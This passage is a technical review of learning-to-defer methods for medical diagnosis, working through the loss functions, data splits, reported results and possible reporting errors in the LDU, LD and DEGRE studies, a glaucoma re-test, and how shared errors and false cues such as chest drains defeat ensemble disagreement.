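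If 55% of both groups were sick, the separate outputs would add no information beyond their average. LDU does not assume whether they add any, but it needs enough data to learn this.

The two entropies are calculated from the 50 probabilities, so they add no information, but they may make the rule easier to learn. To compute the vote entropy from the probabilities, stage two would have to determine which side of 0.5 each one falls on, count the votes and apply a nonlinear function to the count. In the two chest x-ray tasks, however, the vote entropy was zero for every patient, so it could not help.

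LD has more information than LDU. The ensemble calculates its outputs from the patient's x-ray or record, so any information in the 52 numbers is already in the patient's data. A perfectly trained LD network would therefore do at least as well as a perfectly trained LDU system. LDU's advantage is that its rule is easier to learn. A few thousand cases may be enough to find a pattern in 52 numbers that already summarise the diagnosis, but too few to find it in raw images.

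LD can also train diagnosis and deferral together, which helps when the network is too simple to diagnose everyone well. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of patients and a classifier that can only separate diagnoses with a straight line. When the classifier is trained alone, the line fits neither group well. Joint training can fit the line to one group and defer the other to the expert. In 200 simulated trials with an expert suited to one of the groups, their joint method was on average 6.39 percentage points more accurate than a method that trained the classifier separately. LDU trains its 50 networks without a defer option, so they cannot specialise in one group this way. The advantage of joint training should be smaller for large networks, which can often fit both groups.

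### What the loss trains stage two to do

Let *s* stand for stage two's outputs after the softmax, so that the outputs for the diagnoses and for deferral add up to 1. For a patient whose true diagnosis is *t*, the loss that Liu and colleagues publish is

$$L=-\ln s_t-\alpha\ln s_{\text{defer}}.$$

The first term falls as the network assigns more probability to the correct diagnosis, and the second falls as it assigns more to deferral. Both probabilities come from the same total, so increasing one leaves less available for the other. The developer sets the balance between the two terms with the weight α.

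To find what a fully trained network would do, take all patients with the same stage-two inputs *z*, and write $\eta_k(z)$ for the share of them who have diagnosis *k*. Their average loss is

$$-\sum_k \eta_k(z)\ln s_k-\alpha\ln s_{\text{defer}}.$$

The shares $\eta_k$ add up to 1, so all the weights in this expression, including α, add up to 1 + α. Dividing each weight by that total turns them into a set of probabilities. An expression of this form is lowest when the outputs equal those probabilities:

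$$s_k=\frac{\eta_k(z)}{1+\alpha},\qquad s_{\text{defer}}=\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

The network defers when the defer output is the largest, which means when

$$\alpha>\max_k\eta_k(z).$$

When the deferral penalty *c* is constant, this rule is Chow's rule with α = 1 − *c*, applied to a probability that stage two learns from the ensemble's outputs.

At the minimum of the training loss, the defer output is the same for every patient, so whether the system defers depends only on the diagnostic outputs. If α is 0.8, the defer output is 0.44. For a patient whose inputs imply a 93% chance of disease, the outputs for disease and no disease are 0.52 and 0.04, so the system diagnoses disease. For a patient with a 55% chance, they are 0.31 and 0.25, both below 0.44, so it defers.

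In theory, then, a stage-two network with no defer output would do as well. A developer could train it on the same 52 numbers with the ordinary loss for diagnosis and defer the patients with the lowest maximum class probability. Liu and colleagues did not include this comparison, which would have tested whether LDU's benefit comes from the ensemble's outputs alone or also from training a defer class.

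Changing α should also leave the order of patients unchanged, because it only moves the cut-off. So a developer could train stage two once and then choose any deferral rate. Mozannar and Sontag did something similar with chest x-rays and simulated experts. They ranked patients by the gap between the defer logit and the largest diagnostic logit, then set the cut-off to get the exact coverage they wanted. Liu and colleagues instead varied α in training, and separate training runs can rank patients differently even when the theory predicts the same order.

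### The direction of α

Liu and colleagues state that decreasing α encourages deferral, and their results agree. For myocardial infarction, lowering α from 1.31 to 1.23 raised the deferral rate from 38% to 56%. For pleural effusion, lowering it from 0.80 to 0.77 raised the rate from 70% to 82%. Under the published formula, however, a higher α would defer more patients.

The loss in Mozannar and Sontag offers a likely explanation. It uses a record of whether the expert diagnosed each training case correctly. If the expert was wrong, only the term for the correct diagnosis counts. If the expert was right, the loss is

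$$L=-\alpha\ln s_t-\ln s_{\text{defer}},$$

with α on the diagnosis instead of on deferral. Liu and colleagues had no expert labels, but if they treated the clinician as always right, this version would apply to every patient. The same derivation then gives a defer output of 1/(1 + α), and the network defers when

$$\max_k\eta_k(z)<\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The rule defers more patients when α is lower. At α = 1, it defers every patient except those whose diagnosis is certain. This is reasonable because an expert who is always right and has unlimited time should handle every case. Raising α above 1 accounts for the clinician's limited time by making the rule defer fewer patients.

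The formula Liu and colleagues print also follows from Mozannar and Sontag's more general loss, which gives each possible answer a weight equal to the highest cost minus that answer's own cost. If a correct diagnosis costs 0, a wrong one costs 1 and deferral costs *c*, the weights are 1 for the correct diagnosis, 0 for a wrong one and 1 − *c* for deferral, so α = 1 − *c*. Both versions are legitimate, but raising α has opposite effects in the two.

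Neither version fits all the reported values of α. The last two columns of the table show the probability below which a fully trained network would defer. With a cut-off above 1, the network would defer every patient.

| Task | α | Reported deferral rate | Cut-off with α on deferral (as published) | Cut-off with α on the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myocardial infarction | 1.31 | 38% | 1.31 | 0.76 |
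| Myocardial infarction | 1.23 | 56% | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.80 | 70% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.77 | 82% | 0.77 | 1.30 |

If α applies to the diagnosis, the infarction figures make sense, but the system should have deferred every effusion patient and instead retained 18% to 30% of them. If α applies to deferral, the effusion cut-offs are plausible but move in the wrong direction, and the system should have deferred every infarction patient.

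The direction of α's effect is the stronger clue. In the published formula, a higher α pushes the defer output up throughout training, so stopping early would not normally reverse its effect. But stopping early could explain why a network retained some patients when the minimum of its loss would defer them all. For pleural effusion, stage two made 20 passes through the data with plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.00005, which is low for that method. Most likely, α weighted the diagnosis term and the effusion network stopped well short of the minimum. If so, its deferral rate depended partly on how long it was trained. Liu and colleagues' released code should show which loss they used.

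Anyone reusing LDU should settle whether α applies to deferral or diagnosis before choosing its value. A developer who puts the deferral cost at 0.1 and sets α to 0.9, as the published formula implies, would get a cut-off of 0.90. If α applies to diagnosis instead, the same setting would make a fully trained network defer every patient. Choosing α by the deferral rate it produces on separate patients is also safer than treating it as a measured cost.

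### Why stage two needs separate patients

Stage two has to learn when the ensemble is wrong, so its training data should come from patients on whom the ensemble makes mistakes about as often as it does on new patients. The ensemble's own training patients are a poor choice because large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly. The members' predictions for those patients tend to be confident, correct and in agreement, so stage two would learn to defer too rarely.

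For example, suppose that diagnoses with an ensemble average above 0.95 are right 99.9% of the time on training patients but only 85% of the time on new ones. Stage two would learn a probability of 0.999 for these diagnoses. With a cut-off of 0.90, it would retain all these patients, although Chow's rule would defer them if it used the true figure of 85%. Stage two would also have few examples of disagreement to learn from, so its estimate for a patient like B could depend on a handful of cases.

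In the extreme case, the system stops deferring. Mozannar and Sontag found this when they tested an earlier method, by Madras and colleagues, on small photographs in ten classes. They simulated an expert who was perfect on some classes and guessed on the others. During training, the classifier's loss on its training images approached zero while the expert's loss stayed the same, so deferral seemed less and less worthwhile. When the expert was perfect on seven classes or fewer, the system almost never deferred. With eight or nine, it deferred usefully about halfway through training but had stopped by the end. They suggest training the classifier and the deferral rule on different data as one remedy. Mishra and colleagues blame the same problem for the weakness of SelectiveNet's score.

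Liu and colleagues divided their data 70–30 into training and test sets and describe no separate set for stage two. If both stages used the same 70%, stage two probably learned from outputs that were better than the networks would produce for new patients. The effect of this is hard to judge. The x-ray networks made only two to four passes through their training images, which limits memorisation. The infarction networks made 18, but most of their weights were fixed. LDU still deferred many patients, so it did not fail as completely as the method Mozannar and Sontag tested, but it could have underestimated the risk of error for the patients it retained.

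More recently, Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *DEGRE*, trained a small "gating" network on a validation set separate from both the ensemble's training data and the test data. The ensemble makes the diagnosis, and the gating network estimates the probability that it is wrong. The hospital can then choose a deferral threshold without retraining anything. Nguyen Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the quality of the validation set and can worsen under dataset shift.

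Their gating network has much less information than LDU's stage two. It receives the maximum class probability of the ensemble average and a number they call disagreement, which their formula defines as the entropy of the same average. It would therefore receive identical inputs for patients A and B. With two diagnoses, the entropy always falls as the maximum probability rises, so the two inputs carry the same information. The gating network can still improve on a plain threshold if the error rate does not fall steadily as confidence rises, for instance if diagnoses at 0.80 are wrong more often than those at 0.70. However, any such gain would come from learning from past errors, so it would not be evidence about the value of measuring disagreement among members with the same average.

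Patients set aside for stage two can't be used to train the ensemble. With 12,000 training patients, setting aside 20% leaves 9,600 for the ensemble and 2,400 for the deferral rule. If the ensemble is wrong about 10% of those 2,400, the rule has only 240 mistakes from which to learn its 15,700 weights. A rule that used only the ensemble's average and one measure of disagreement would need far fewer examples, so it might do better despite having less information.

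Cross-fitting takes more computation, but stage two can learn from every patient. The developer divides the patients into five groups and, for each group, trains an ensemble on the other four. Every patient then has outputs from networks that were not trained on that patient. With 50 networks per ensemble, this would take 250 networks, plus a final ensemble trained on all patients. Sadib and colleagues' thyroid study already has the necessary outputs on a smaller scale, with five networks for each of five groups.

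With cross-fitting, member 17 for one group of patients is a different network from member 17 for another, so the inputs to stage two should not depend on the order of the members. Sorting each patient's probabilities from lowest to highest removes the problem, as does replacing them with an average and a measure of spread. All images from one patient should stay in the same group, because a network trained on one of a patient's x-rays may perform unusually well on another.

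Choosing α or the threshold also requires separate data. Mozannar and Sontag recommend splitting the training data, for example 80–20, and training the network on the larger part. The developer then adjusts the network on the smaller part with several values of α, and uses a separate validation set to choose α and the threshold together. The developer uses the test patients only after making all these choices, because tuning on those patients would tend to make the reported error rate too low.

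## What the tests of learned rules show

Liu and colleagues tested LDU on four diagnostic tasks, each with the larger group trimmed and 30% of the cases kept for testing.

| Task | Data | Cases | Test cases | F1 of one network without deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myocardial infarction | Intensive-care discharge summaries | 13,805 | about 4,140 | 0.74 |
| Any comorbidity | Hospital and claims records, 16 features each | 14,726 | about 4,420 | 0.70 |
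| Pleural effusion | Chest x-rays | 17,102 | about 5,130 | 0.84 |
| Pneumothorax | Chest x-rays | 15,838 | about 4,750 | 0.63 |

The comorbidity task is to determine whether a patient has any of the serious long-term conditions on the Charlson index, a standard list. The infarction task is an odd test of diagnosis, because doctors write a discharge summary after making the diagnosis and often name it there. The network may therefore rely more on finding the stated diagnosis than on working it out.

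To compare the methods, Liu and colleagues looked for settings at which LDU and LD had the same F1 among retained patients.

| Task | F1 of both methods | Deferred by LD | Deferred by LDU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myocardial infarction | 0.88 | 55% | 38% |
| Any comorbidity | 0.82 | 54% | 49% |
| Pleural effusion | 0.96 | 69% | 36% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.84 | 75% | 51% |

Direct triage (DT) nearly matched LDU on infarction. At an F1 of 0.90, DT deferred 51% of patients and LDU deferred 49%, a difference that could easily disappear with another sample of test patients. On comorbidities, all 50 networks gave the same prediction for 86% of patients, so DT could defer at most 14%, which raised F1 only from 0.70 to 0.73. DT could not run on the x-rays because every patient had a vote entropy of zero.

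### Errors per thousand patients

The published accuracies allow a comparison without F1. For every 1,000 patients who enter the system, the number of wrong diagnoses that no clinician would see is 1,000 times the coverage times the error rate among retained patients.

| Task | LD: deferred | LD: errors left | LDU: deferred | LDU: errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myocardial infarction | 550 | 72 | 380 | 62 |
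| Any comorbidity | 540 | 87 | 490 | 102 |
| Pleural effusion | 690 | 12 | 360 | 26 |
| Pneumothorax | 750 | 60 | 510 | 83 |

On infarction, LDU left fewer errors than LD and diagnosed more patients. On the other three tasks, it diagnosed more patients but also left more errors. For pleural effusion, it diagnosed a net 330 more patients than LD with 13 more errors, an error rate of 4% on the additional patients. For pneumothorax, it diagnosed 240 more patients with 23 more errors, a rate of about 10%. The error rate among the patients LD retained was 24%, so LDU was clearly selecting easier patients.

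The comorbidity result is much weaker. LDU diagnosed 50 more patients than LD and made about 15 more errors, a rate of 30%. Rounding in the published accuracies alone could put the rate anywhere from 20% to 40%. The network without deferral had an F1 of 0.70, so it may well have been wrong about that often. If so, LD could have matched LDU's result by diagnosing 50 of its deferred patients chosen at random.

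### Which class the F1 describes

Equal F1 scores would be a reasonable basis for comparison if they measured how well each method diagnosed the disease. For several of the published results, they probably don't. The F1 for either class follows from accuracy *A*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *t*. The share of sick patients among those retained is

$$p=\frac{A-t}{s-t},$$

and the two possible F1 scores are

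$$F_{\text{sick}}=\frac{2sp}{2sp+1-A},\qquad F_{\text{healthy}}=\frac{2t(1-p)}{2t(1-p)+1-A}.$$

| Task and method | Published F1 | Calculated for the sick | Calculated for the healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infarction, LD | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Infarction, LDU | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Comorbidity, LD | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Comorbidity, LDU | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Pneumothorax, LD | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
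| Pneumothorax, LDU | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Effusion, LDU, 36% deferred | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Effusion, LDU, 70% deferred | 0.992 | 0.987 | 0.992 |
| Effusion, LDU, 74% deferred | 0.993 | 0.986 | 0.993 |
| Effusion, LDU, 78% deferred | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.996 |
| Effusion, LDU, 82% deferred | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

Because this arithmetic uses rounded values, the comorbidity rows, the pneumothorax row for LDU and the effusion row at 36% could fit either class. The other seven rows fit only the healthy class, whatever the unrounded values were. LD on pneumothorax, discussed earlier, is the clearest case. Averaging the F1 over both classes would not produce the published numbers either. The table omits LD on effusion because its sensitivity and specificity are too close together to determine *p*.

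If the columns are labeled correctly, LD missed much more disease than LDU despite their equal F1 scores. LD had a sensitivity of 0.70 for infarction and 0.42 for pneumothorax, compared with 0.94 and 0.85 for LDU. Per 1,000 patients, LD would miss about 53 infarctions and raise about 19 false alarms, while LDU would miss about 22 and raise about 40. The comparison at equal F1 would then understate LDU's advantage for a hospital that worries most about missed disease.

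Alternatively, the column labels may be wrong. If the program treated the healthy class as positive when it computed sensitivity and specificity, but not when it computed F1, the sensitivity and specificity columns would be swapped and the F1 would describe the disease. LD would then miss only 19 infarctions per 1,000 patients, and LDU 40. On pneumothorax, LD would have a sensitivity of 0.94 and LDU 0.82. At the highest deferral rate, about 90% of the retained patients would have a pleural effusion, not the 10% estimated earlier.

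The published numbers are consistent with both explanations, so they don't show which method misses less disease. Counts of correct and incorrect diagnoses in each class would show which does. Until those counts are available, the study's figures for deferral and total error are safer to rely on than its other results.

### Where LDU's advantage could come from

LDU differs from LD in its number of networks, its two-stage training and the inputs to its deferral rule. Any of these could explain why it defers fewer patients. Four further comparisons would have separated them:

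| Comparison | What it would test |
|---|---|
| A threshold on the average of the 50 networks | Whether a learned rule adds anything to a simple one |
| Stage two trained on the average alone | Whether the members' separate outputs matter |
| Stage two trained without the two entropies | Whether the uncertainty scores matter |
| Fifty LD networks with their outputs averaged | Whether LD only lacked an ensemble |

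Liu and colleagues ran none of these, so the gap between 36% and 69% on effusion does not measure the value of uncertainty information, despite what the method's name suggests.

Vote entropy cannot explain LDU's gains on the x-rays, since it never varied there. Ensemble entropy did badly on its own. In an earlier version of their paper, Liu and colleagues show F1 falling in all four tasks as they used it to defer more patients. Part of that fall may come from how they computed F1. The published entropy formula favours deferring patients whom the members consider probably healthy, and if F1 is computed for the healthy class, removing correctly cleared patients lowers it even when no errors are added. Still, the most likely source of LDU's success on the x-rays is the 50 probabilities themselves.

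The members' probabilities evidently held enough information to find patients whom the system could diagnose safely, but DT used only the members' votes. A threshold on the ensemble's average probability would have ranked the same x-rays without a second stage of training. DT's failure is therefore evidence against vote entropy but not against a threshold on the ensemble's probabilities, which might have done as well as LDU or much worse.

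Liu and colleagues also claim that LDU is more predictable. As they lowered α on the infarction task, LDU's F1 and deferral rate rose steadily, while LD's fluctuated. A hospital would prefer the steadier method, but LD's fluctuations could be ordinary variation between training runs. Each new value of α requires training a new LD network on the discharge summaries, whereas LDU retrains only its small second stage on the same 52 numbers.

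On comorbidities, where the diagnostic network is small, LD's results also rose steadily. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because a small network has little epistemic uncertainty, but it may instead be because a small network varies less when retrained. Training LD several times at a single value of α would show how much of the fluctuation is unrelated to α.

Such variation can be large for individual patients. In *Individual predictions matter*, Zech, Forde and Littman (2019) used 78,468 chest x-rays to fine-tune 50 copies of DenseNet-121, the network design that Liu and colleagues used for x-rays. The copies started from the same ImageNet weights and differed only in the order of their training examples. Zech and colleagues ranked the test x-rays by predicted risk for each of 14 findings. On average, the highest and lowest of an x-ray's 50 predictions were 43 percentile points apart.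 One x-ray's predicted risk of pneumonia ranged from the 48th to the 95th percentile.

The overall results hardly changed. AUC, the chance that a network gives a random sick patient a higher risk than a random healthy one, varied by only 0.004 for effusion across the middle 95% of the copies. A network's published AUC can therefore stay nearly the same while each retraining changes which patients it sends to the clinician. Zech and colleagues found that averaging ten copies cut the typical variation, relative to the mean prediction, from 0.543 to 0.169. Averaging ten independent sources of noise would cut it by almost the same amount, to 0.172 (0.543 divided by the square root of ten). Some of LDU's steadiness may come from this averaging effect, and a plain ensemble average would then be steadier for the same reason.

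The study also gives no confidence intervals or repeated runs. Liu and colleagues mention no validation set, so they may have chosen the values of α using the test results. They did not test on patients from another institution, and three of the four tasks use data from the same Boston hospital.

### Fifty identical votes

The unanimous votes on the x-rays are suspicious. In the experiment by Zech and colleagues, the highest of the 50 probabilities for an x-ray was typically about 24 times the lowest for pneumothorax and 11 times for effusion, even though the networks shared starting weights. Liu and colleagues describe their networks as randomly initialized, which should if anything make them differ more.

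Networks can give a wide range of probabilities and still all vote the same way. Pneumothorax is rare in the data that Zech and colleagues used, and the average predicted probability was 4.6%. Fifty networks could give an x-ray probabilities from 1% to 24% and all vote "no". But about half the x-rays in Liu and colleagues' trimmed data come from patients with the disease, and a single network reached an F1 of only 0.63 on pneumothorax. Many patients should therefore have had probabilities near 0.5, where small differences between networks change votes.

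If each of the 50 networks had a 99.9% chance of voting with the majority, independently of the others, all 50 would agree on $0.999^{50}$, or about 95%, of x-rays. They would split on the other 5%, which is more than 200 x-rays in the pneumothorax test set. Real networks are not independent, and the next section looks at why they can share errors. Even so, it is remarkable that the networks never split in either task.

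Liu and colleagues suggest overconfidence as the cause. That would explain why each network's probability was close to 0 or 1, but not why all 50 networks would agree on a difficult film. The networks could have been nearly identical, or a program could have miscounted their votes so that they only appeared to agree. Checking the released code and the members' probabilities should show which happened. If the program did miscount the votes, DT has not yet been properly tested on these x-rays.

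### An independent test on glaucoma

Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, re-implemented LDU with ten networks instead of 50 and tested it on a new task, detecting glaucoma in photographs of the retina. About 3% of their 101,442 images show glaucoma. They kept that imbalance in the test set, which holds about a tenth of the images, so the task is much closer to screening than it was with the original study's trimmed datasets.

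They compared LDU with a one-stage method that, like LD, trains a defer class together with the diagnoses, but uses a newer loss function. They also tested five uncertainty scores with a threshold. One score was a single network's class probability. Each of the other four was the variance of ten predictions from a deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout, a Bayesian network or SWAG, which samples variants of a network from the later part of one training run. At each deferral rate, they measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on the retained images.

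Both learned methods deferred useful cases at first, but performance on the retained images began to fall after about 15% deferral for one method and 40% for the other. LDU did poorly, mostly deferring images with glaucoma whether or not it would have diagnosed them correctly. When Wundram and Baumgartner added noise to the images, LDU was more likely to defer correct diagnoses than wrong ones at every deferral rate. Thresholds on the single network's class probability, the Bayesian network's variance and SWAG's variance all raised balanced accuracy as more images went to the expert, but thresholds on dropout variance made performance worse.

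LDU defers glaucoma cases more often than healthy ones partly because its loss trains it to defer doubtful cases. If 97% of patients are healthy and most healthy eyes are easy to clear, the doubtful cases will include a large share of the glaucoma cases. LDU detected only 44% of the glaucoma images when it deferred nobody, so many of them were hard for it to classify.

Balanced accuracy can also fall when deferral is doing some good. Take 10,000 images, 300 of them with glaucoma, and LDU's published performance without deferral:

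| | No deferral | After deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma found by the model | 133 | 0 |
| Glaucoma missed by the model | 167 | 67 |
| False alarms | 184 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy of the model | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The second column shows an invented rule that defers every image the model classified as glaucoma, along with 100 of the cases it missed. The model classifies none of the retained images as glaucoma, so its balanced accuracy is no better than chance. However, 100 fewer people with glaucoma receive a negative result. A falling curve therefore does not prove that a rule harms patients, but it does show that the model has stopped diagnosing the disease and only clears people.

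This objection does not excuse LDU's weaker result, because Wundram and Baumgartner judged every method by the same measure and several did better than LDU. They also found LDU hard to control. They trained it with ten weights on the defer loss, and slight changes in the weight changed the deferral rate so much that they obtained few results at high rates.

The rarity of glaucoma probably contributed to this. If most images have a predicted probability of being healthy between 0.97 and 0.99, moving the cut-off through this narrow range changes the result from deferring a few images to deferring most of them. The uncertainty scores were also close together, and at some thresholds the deferral rate jumped straight to 100%. With either method, a hospital can avoid the problem by ranking its patients and fixing the deferral rate, as described earlier.

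The most relevant result for a hospital choosing between one network and an ensemble is that the single network's class probability worked on ordinary test images, while LDU, with ten networks, did not. The evidence is limited because it comes from one dataset with only about 300 glaucoma images in the test set, so an estimate of sensitivity could be off by six percentage points. Wundram and Baumgartner thresholded the ensemble's variance rather than its average, so neither study compares LDU with its simplest alternative, a threshold on the average of the same networks.

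### DEGRE

The strongest results for a learned rule come from DEGRE, the gating network described earlier. Nguyen Hong and colleagues tested it on twelve public sets of medical scans, with ensembles of three and five networks. They report that it reduced AURC by an average of 68.2% compared with a threshold on the ensemble's maximum class probability, which is the right baseline and is missing from the other two studies.

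The paper tabulates results for six of the twelve datasets and does not state the size of the test sets. The sizes can be worked out from the rejection rates, because each rate is a whole number of images divided by the total. For example, the rates on one dataset include 6.67%, 13.33%, 16.67% and 56.67%, which correspond to 2, 4, 5 and 17 images out of 30. The table gives AURC for the five-network ensembles. Isotonic regression recalibrates the confidence scores with a curve that never reverses their order.

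| Dataset | Test images | Threshold on the average | With isotonic regression | DEGRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-QU-Ex (x-ray) | 420 | 0.0009 | 0.0013 | 0.0008 |
| SARS-CoV-2 (CT) | 373 | 0.0058 | 0.0058 | 0.0020 |
| Intracranial haemorrhage (CT) | 324 | 0.0221 | 0.0221 | 0.0043 |
| Head CT haemorrhage | 30 | 0.0334 | 0.0329 | 0.0089 |
| Brain tumour (MRI) | 399 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Brain cancer (MRI) | 602 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

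The average AURC over these six datasets falls 74%, from 0.0105 to 0.0027. More than half of that fall comes from the 30 head CT images. The average of the six percentage reductions, which counts each dataset equally, is 52%. On three of the datasets the difference is 0.0001, the smallest the published rounding can show.

The ensemble misdiagnosed only three of the 30 head CT images. By the AURC formula, moving one of those three from 13th to 26th place in the confidence ranking lowers AURC by 0.024, almost exactly the gain that Nguyen Hong and colleagues report on this dataset. The "24x improvement" they highlight here compares DEGRE with the energy score, whose AURC was 0.2174. Deferring at random would give about 0.10, so the energy score did about twice as badly as chance. Its sign may have been reversed, but it is a poor baseline in any case.

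DEGRE's results provide little evidence about disagreement among ensemble members. The abstract describes the gating network's second input as variance among the members, but the printed formula gives the entropy of the ensemble average, which adds no information beyond the maximum class probability when there are two diagnoses. Nguyen Hong and colleagues don't give the number of classes, but the three CT tasks, where DEGRE's gains are largest, look like yes-or-no questions.

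If the printed formula is right, the gate can beat a plain threshold on such tasks only where errors do not become steadily rarer as confidence rises. Isotonic regression cannot learn such a pattern, and it left AURC unchanged on the SARS-CoV-2 and intracranial haemorrhage scans. For the gate to cut AURC from 0.0221 to 0.0043, the ensemble would have to be wrong unusually often within some range of high confidence, and that range would have to be the same in the validation and test images. This is possible but would be surprising. It is at least as likely that the code computes the variance and the paper prints the wrong formula, in which case disagreement among the ensemble's members may have helped.

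The haemorrhage figures are also inconsistent. With five networks, DEGRE rejected 24 of the 324 images, nine of which are listed as failures in a breakdown. The published accuracy implies about 14 more errors among the 300 accepted images. Even with those 14 errors ranked as late as possible, the AURC would be at least about 0.0047, but the table lists 0.0043. Nguyen Hong and colleagues report averaging results over three runs, which might explain a small mismatch, but most of the accuracies in their table correspond to whole numbers of images in a single test set.

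Nguyen Hong and colleagues compared a threshold on confidence alone, a fixed formula combining confidence with their disagreement score, and the full gate. Adding the score by the fixed formula lowered AURC on head CT from 0.0334 to 0.0282 but raised it on SARS-CoV-2 from 0.0058 to 0.0081. They did not remove the score from the gate and train it on confidence alone, so there is no way to tell whether the gain comes from the score or from learning on past errors, which a gate without the score could do just as well.

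*A Dirichlet Distribution-Based Trust-Adaptive Ensemble Approach for Pneumonia Classification* (2026) describes another ensemble tested on too few images to compare deferral rules reliably. The system classifies children's chest x-rays by combining the yes-or-no predictions of eight pretrained models, weighting each model by a running trust score, and it can answer "indeterminate". On a test set of 200 images, a simple majority vote made 11 errors (94.5% accuracy). If one deferral rule caught eight of those errors and another caught six, the difference of two images would be too small to show which rule was better.

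## Shared errors and patients unlike the training data

Disagreement among ensemble members should help most with patients unlike any in the training data. Training pushes the members towards the same answers for familiar patients, but they can still differ on unfamiliar ones.

A simple network that adds up weighted image features shows how this happens. A new type of implant might appear as a feature that was always zero in the training images. Training changes a weight only when its input is not zero, so each member's weight for the implant keeps its random starting value. If a patient's other features give a logit gap (sick minus healthy) of −1 in all five members, each would predict a 27% chance of disease without the implant. If the implant feature has a value of 3 and the members' weights for it are −0.8, −0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, their predictions become 3%, 13%, 33%, 62% and 88%.

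Now suppose all five members started from the same pretrained weights, with a weight of 0.5 for the implant. Every member then gives the patient a 62% chance of disease. The implant has changed the diagnosis, but the members all agree, so comparing their predictions doesn't reveal the problem.

The effect occurs with medical images. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) used three networks with different random seeds to outline brain tumours. When the scans were artificially corrupted, the networks' disagreement rose even though a single network's confidence did not respond. The disagreement stayed small, however, so the useful signal was its rise above the normal level, not whether it crossed a fixed threshold. On ordinary scans, the ensemble was only slightly better than one network. Artificial corruption also only roughly imitates the differences between real hospitals.

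### Errors that all members share

Disagreement cannot reveal an error that every member makes. Write member *m*'s logit gap for a patient as

$$g_m=g^*+b+e_m,$$

where $g^*$ is the correct value, *b* is the error common to all members and $e_m$ is the member's own error. Averaging more members shrinks the contribution of the $e_m$ but leaves *b* unchanged. The difference between any two members is $e_m-e_n$, so *b* cancels out. Fifty members reveal no more about it than five.

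Ensemble members can share errors for many reasons. If the radiology reports behind the training labels missed small pneumothoraces, every member learns to classify such x-rays as healthy. If the network design shrinks each image until a faint line disappears, no member can detect the line. Members can also learn the same false cue, a feature that accompanies the disease in the training data but isn't a sign of it. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) argues that a model's uncertainty inherits any false cue the model has learned, which leads to confident mistakes. It demonstrates this on a toy task in which one feature determines the answer and another usually accompanies it. A Bayesian version of the model had the same problem.

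A patient from a new hospital may also resemble training patients who had a different diagnosis. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) describes malignant skin lesions from a hospital outside the training data that were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant lesions in training. They resembled the benign ones, and the classifier called some of them benign with high confidence. Ensemble members are unlikely to extrapolate differently for such a lesion, because it lies close to many training examples with the other diagnosis.

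### A chest drain as a false cue

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a drain, which is easy to see on an x-ray. Many x-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show a patient who already has a drain. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) describes the same problem for pleural effusion. It notes that patients with the disease but no drain or other device matter most clinically, because they may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

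Suppose an ensemble has trained on 10,000 invented x-rays:

| | Drain visible | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 400 | 100 |
| No pneumothorax | 100 | 9,400 |

Every member learns to detect only the drain. It assigns an 80% probability of pneumothorax to patients with a drain and about 1% to patients without a drain. On new patients with the same mix, these probabilities are perfectly calibrated and the ensemble is 98% accurate, but it misses every untreated pneumothorax.

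For one of these untreated patients, the five members give pneumothorax probabilities of 0.008, 0.009, 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012. The ensemble predicts "no pneumothorax" with a confidence of 0.99. All five members vote the same way, and mutual information is about 0.0001, far below the thresholds of 0.007 to 0.011 in the thyroid study.

If the hospital defers the least confident 5%, it sends clinicians all 500 patients with drains, which removes 100 false alarms but none of the missed cases. If it defers 20%, the other 1,500 patients are selected from the 9,500 without drains by trivial differences in probability. On average, they include about 16 of the 100 untreated patients. The remaining 84 get a negative result that no clinician checks. Neither the ensemble's average output nor the disagreement among its members identifies the missed cases, because the members use no information from the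 lung.

Real members are unlikely to be this uniform. One might rely on the drain and another partly on the edge of the collapsed lung, so they could disagree about an untreated patient. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) found something similar in ensembles of three and five networks trained on altered images of handwritten digits. When the false cue predicted the label perfectly in training, the members were fully confident and disagreed completely on almost every test image. Weaker cues did not have this effect. A strong false cue can therefore make members agree or disagree, depending on what else they have learned.

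Researchers could check which happens with pneumothorax by comparing how much the ensemble's models disagree on untreated and treated patients. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2023) provides some of the data for this, since it identifies drains in a subset of pneumothorax x-rays. The comparison would also help explain the unanimous votes in Liu and colleagues' x-ray tasks, which a shared cue could have caused.

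### The thyroid ensemble on a second dataset

Sadib and colleagues tested their thyroid policy on a second public collection, TN3K. They trained a new five-member ensemble on the original dataset, fixed its weights, calibration and thresholds, and ran it on 614 TN3K images. AUC was 0.787, compared with 0.938 in the internal tests. The typical gap between predicted and observed probabilities rose from 0.014 to 0.190.

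The policy sent 83.7% of the TN3K images to a radiologist. That figure is not comparable with the 31.1% in the internal tests, because it comes from a stricter first step. The threshold on mutual information let through half of the development images in one case and 80% in the other. Sadib and colleagues also report the TN3K result for the 80% setting:

| | Internal tests, 80% setting | TN3K, 80% setting | TN3K, 50% setting |
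|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to a radiologist | 31.1% | 63.0% | 83.7% |
| Biopsy recommended | 60.0% | 36.0% | 15.3% |
| "No biopsy" suggested | 8.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
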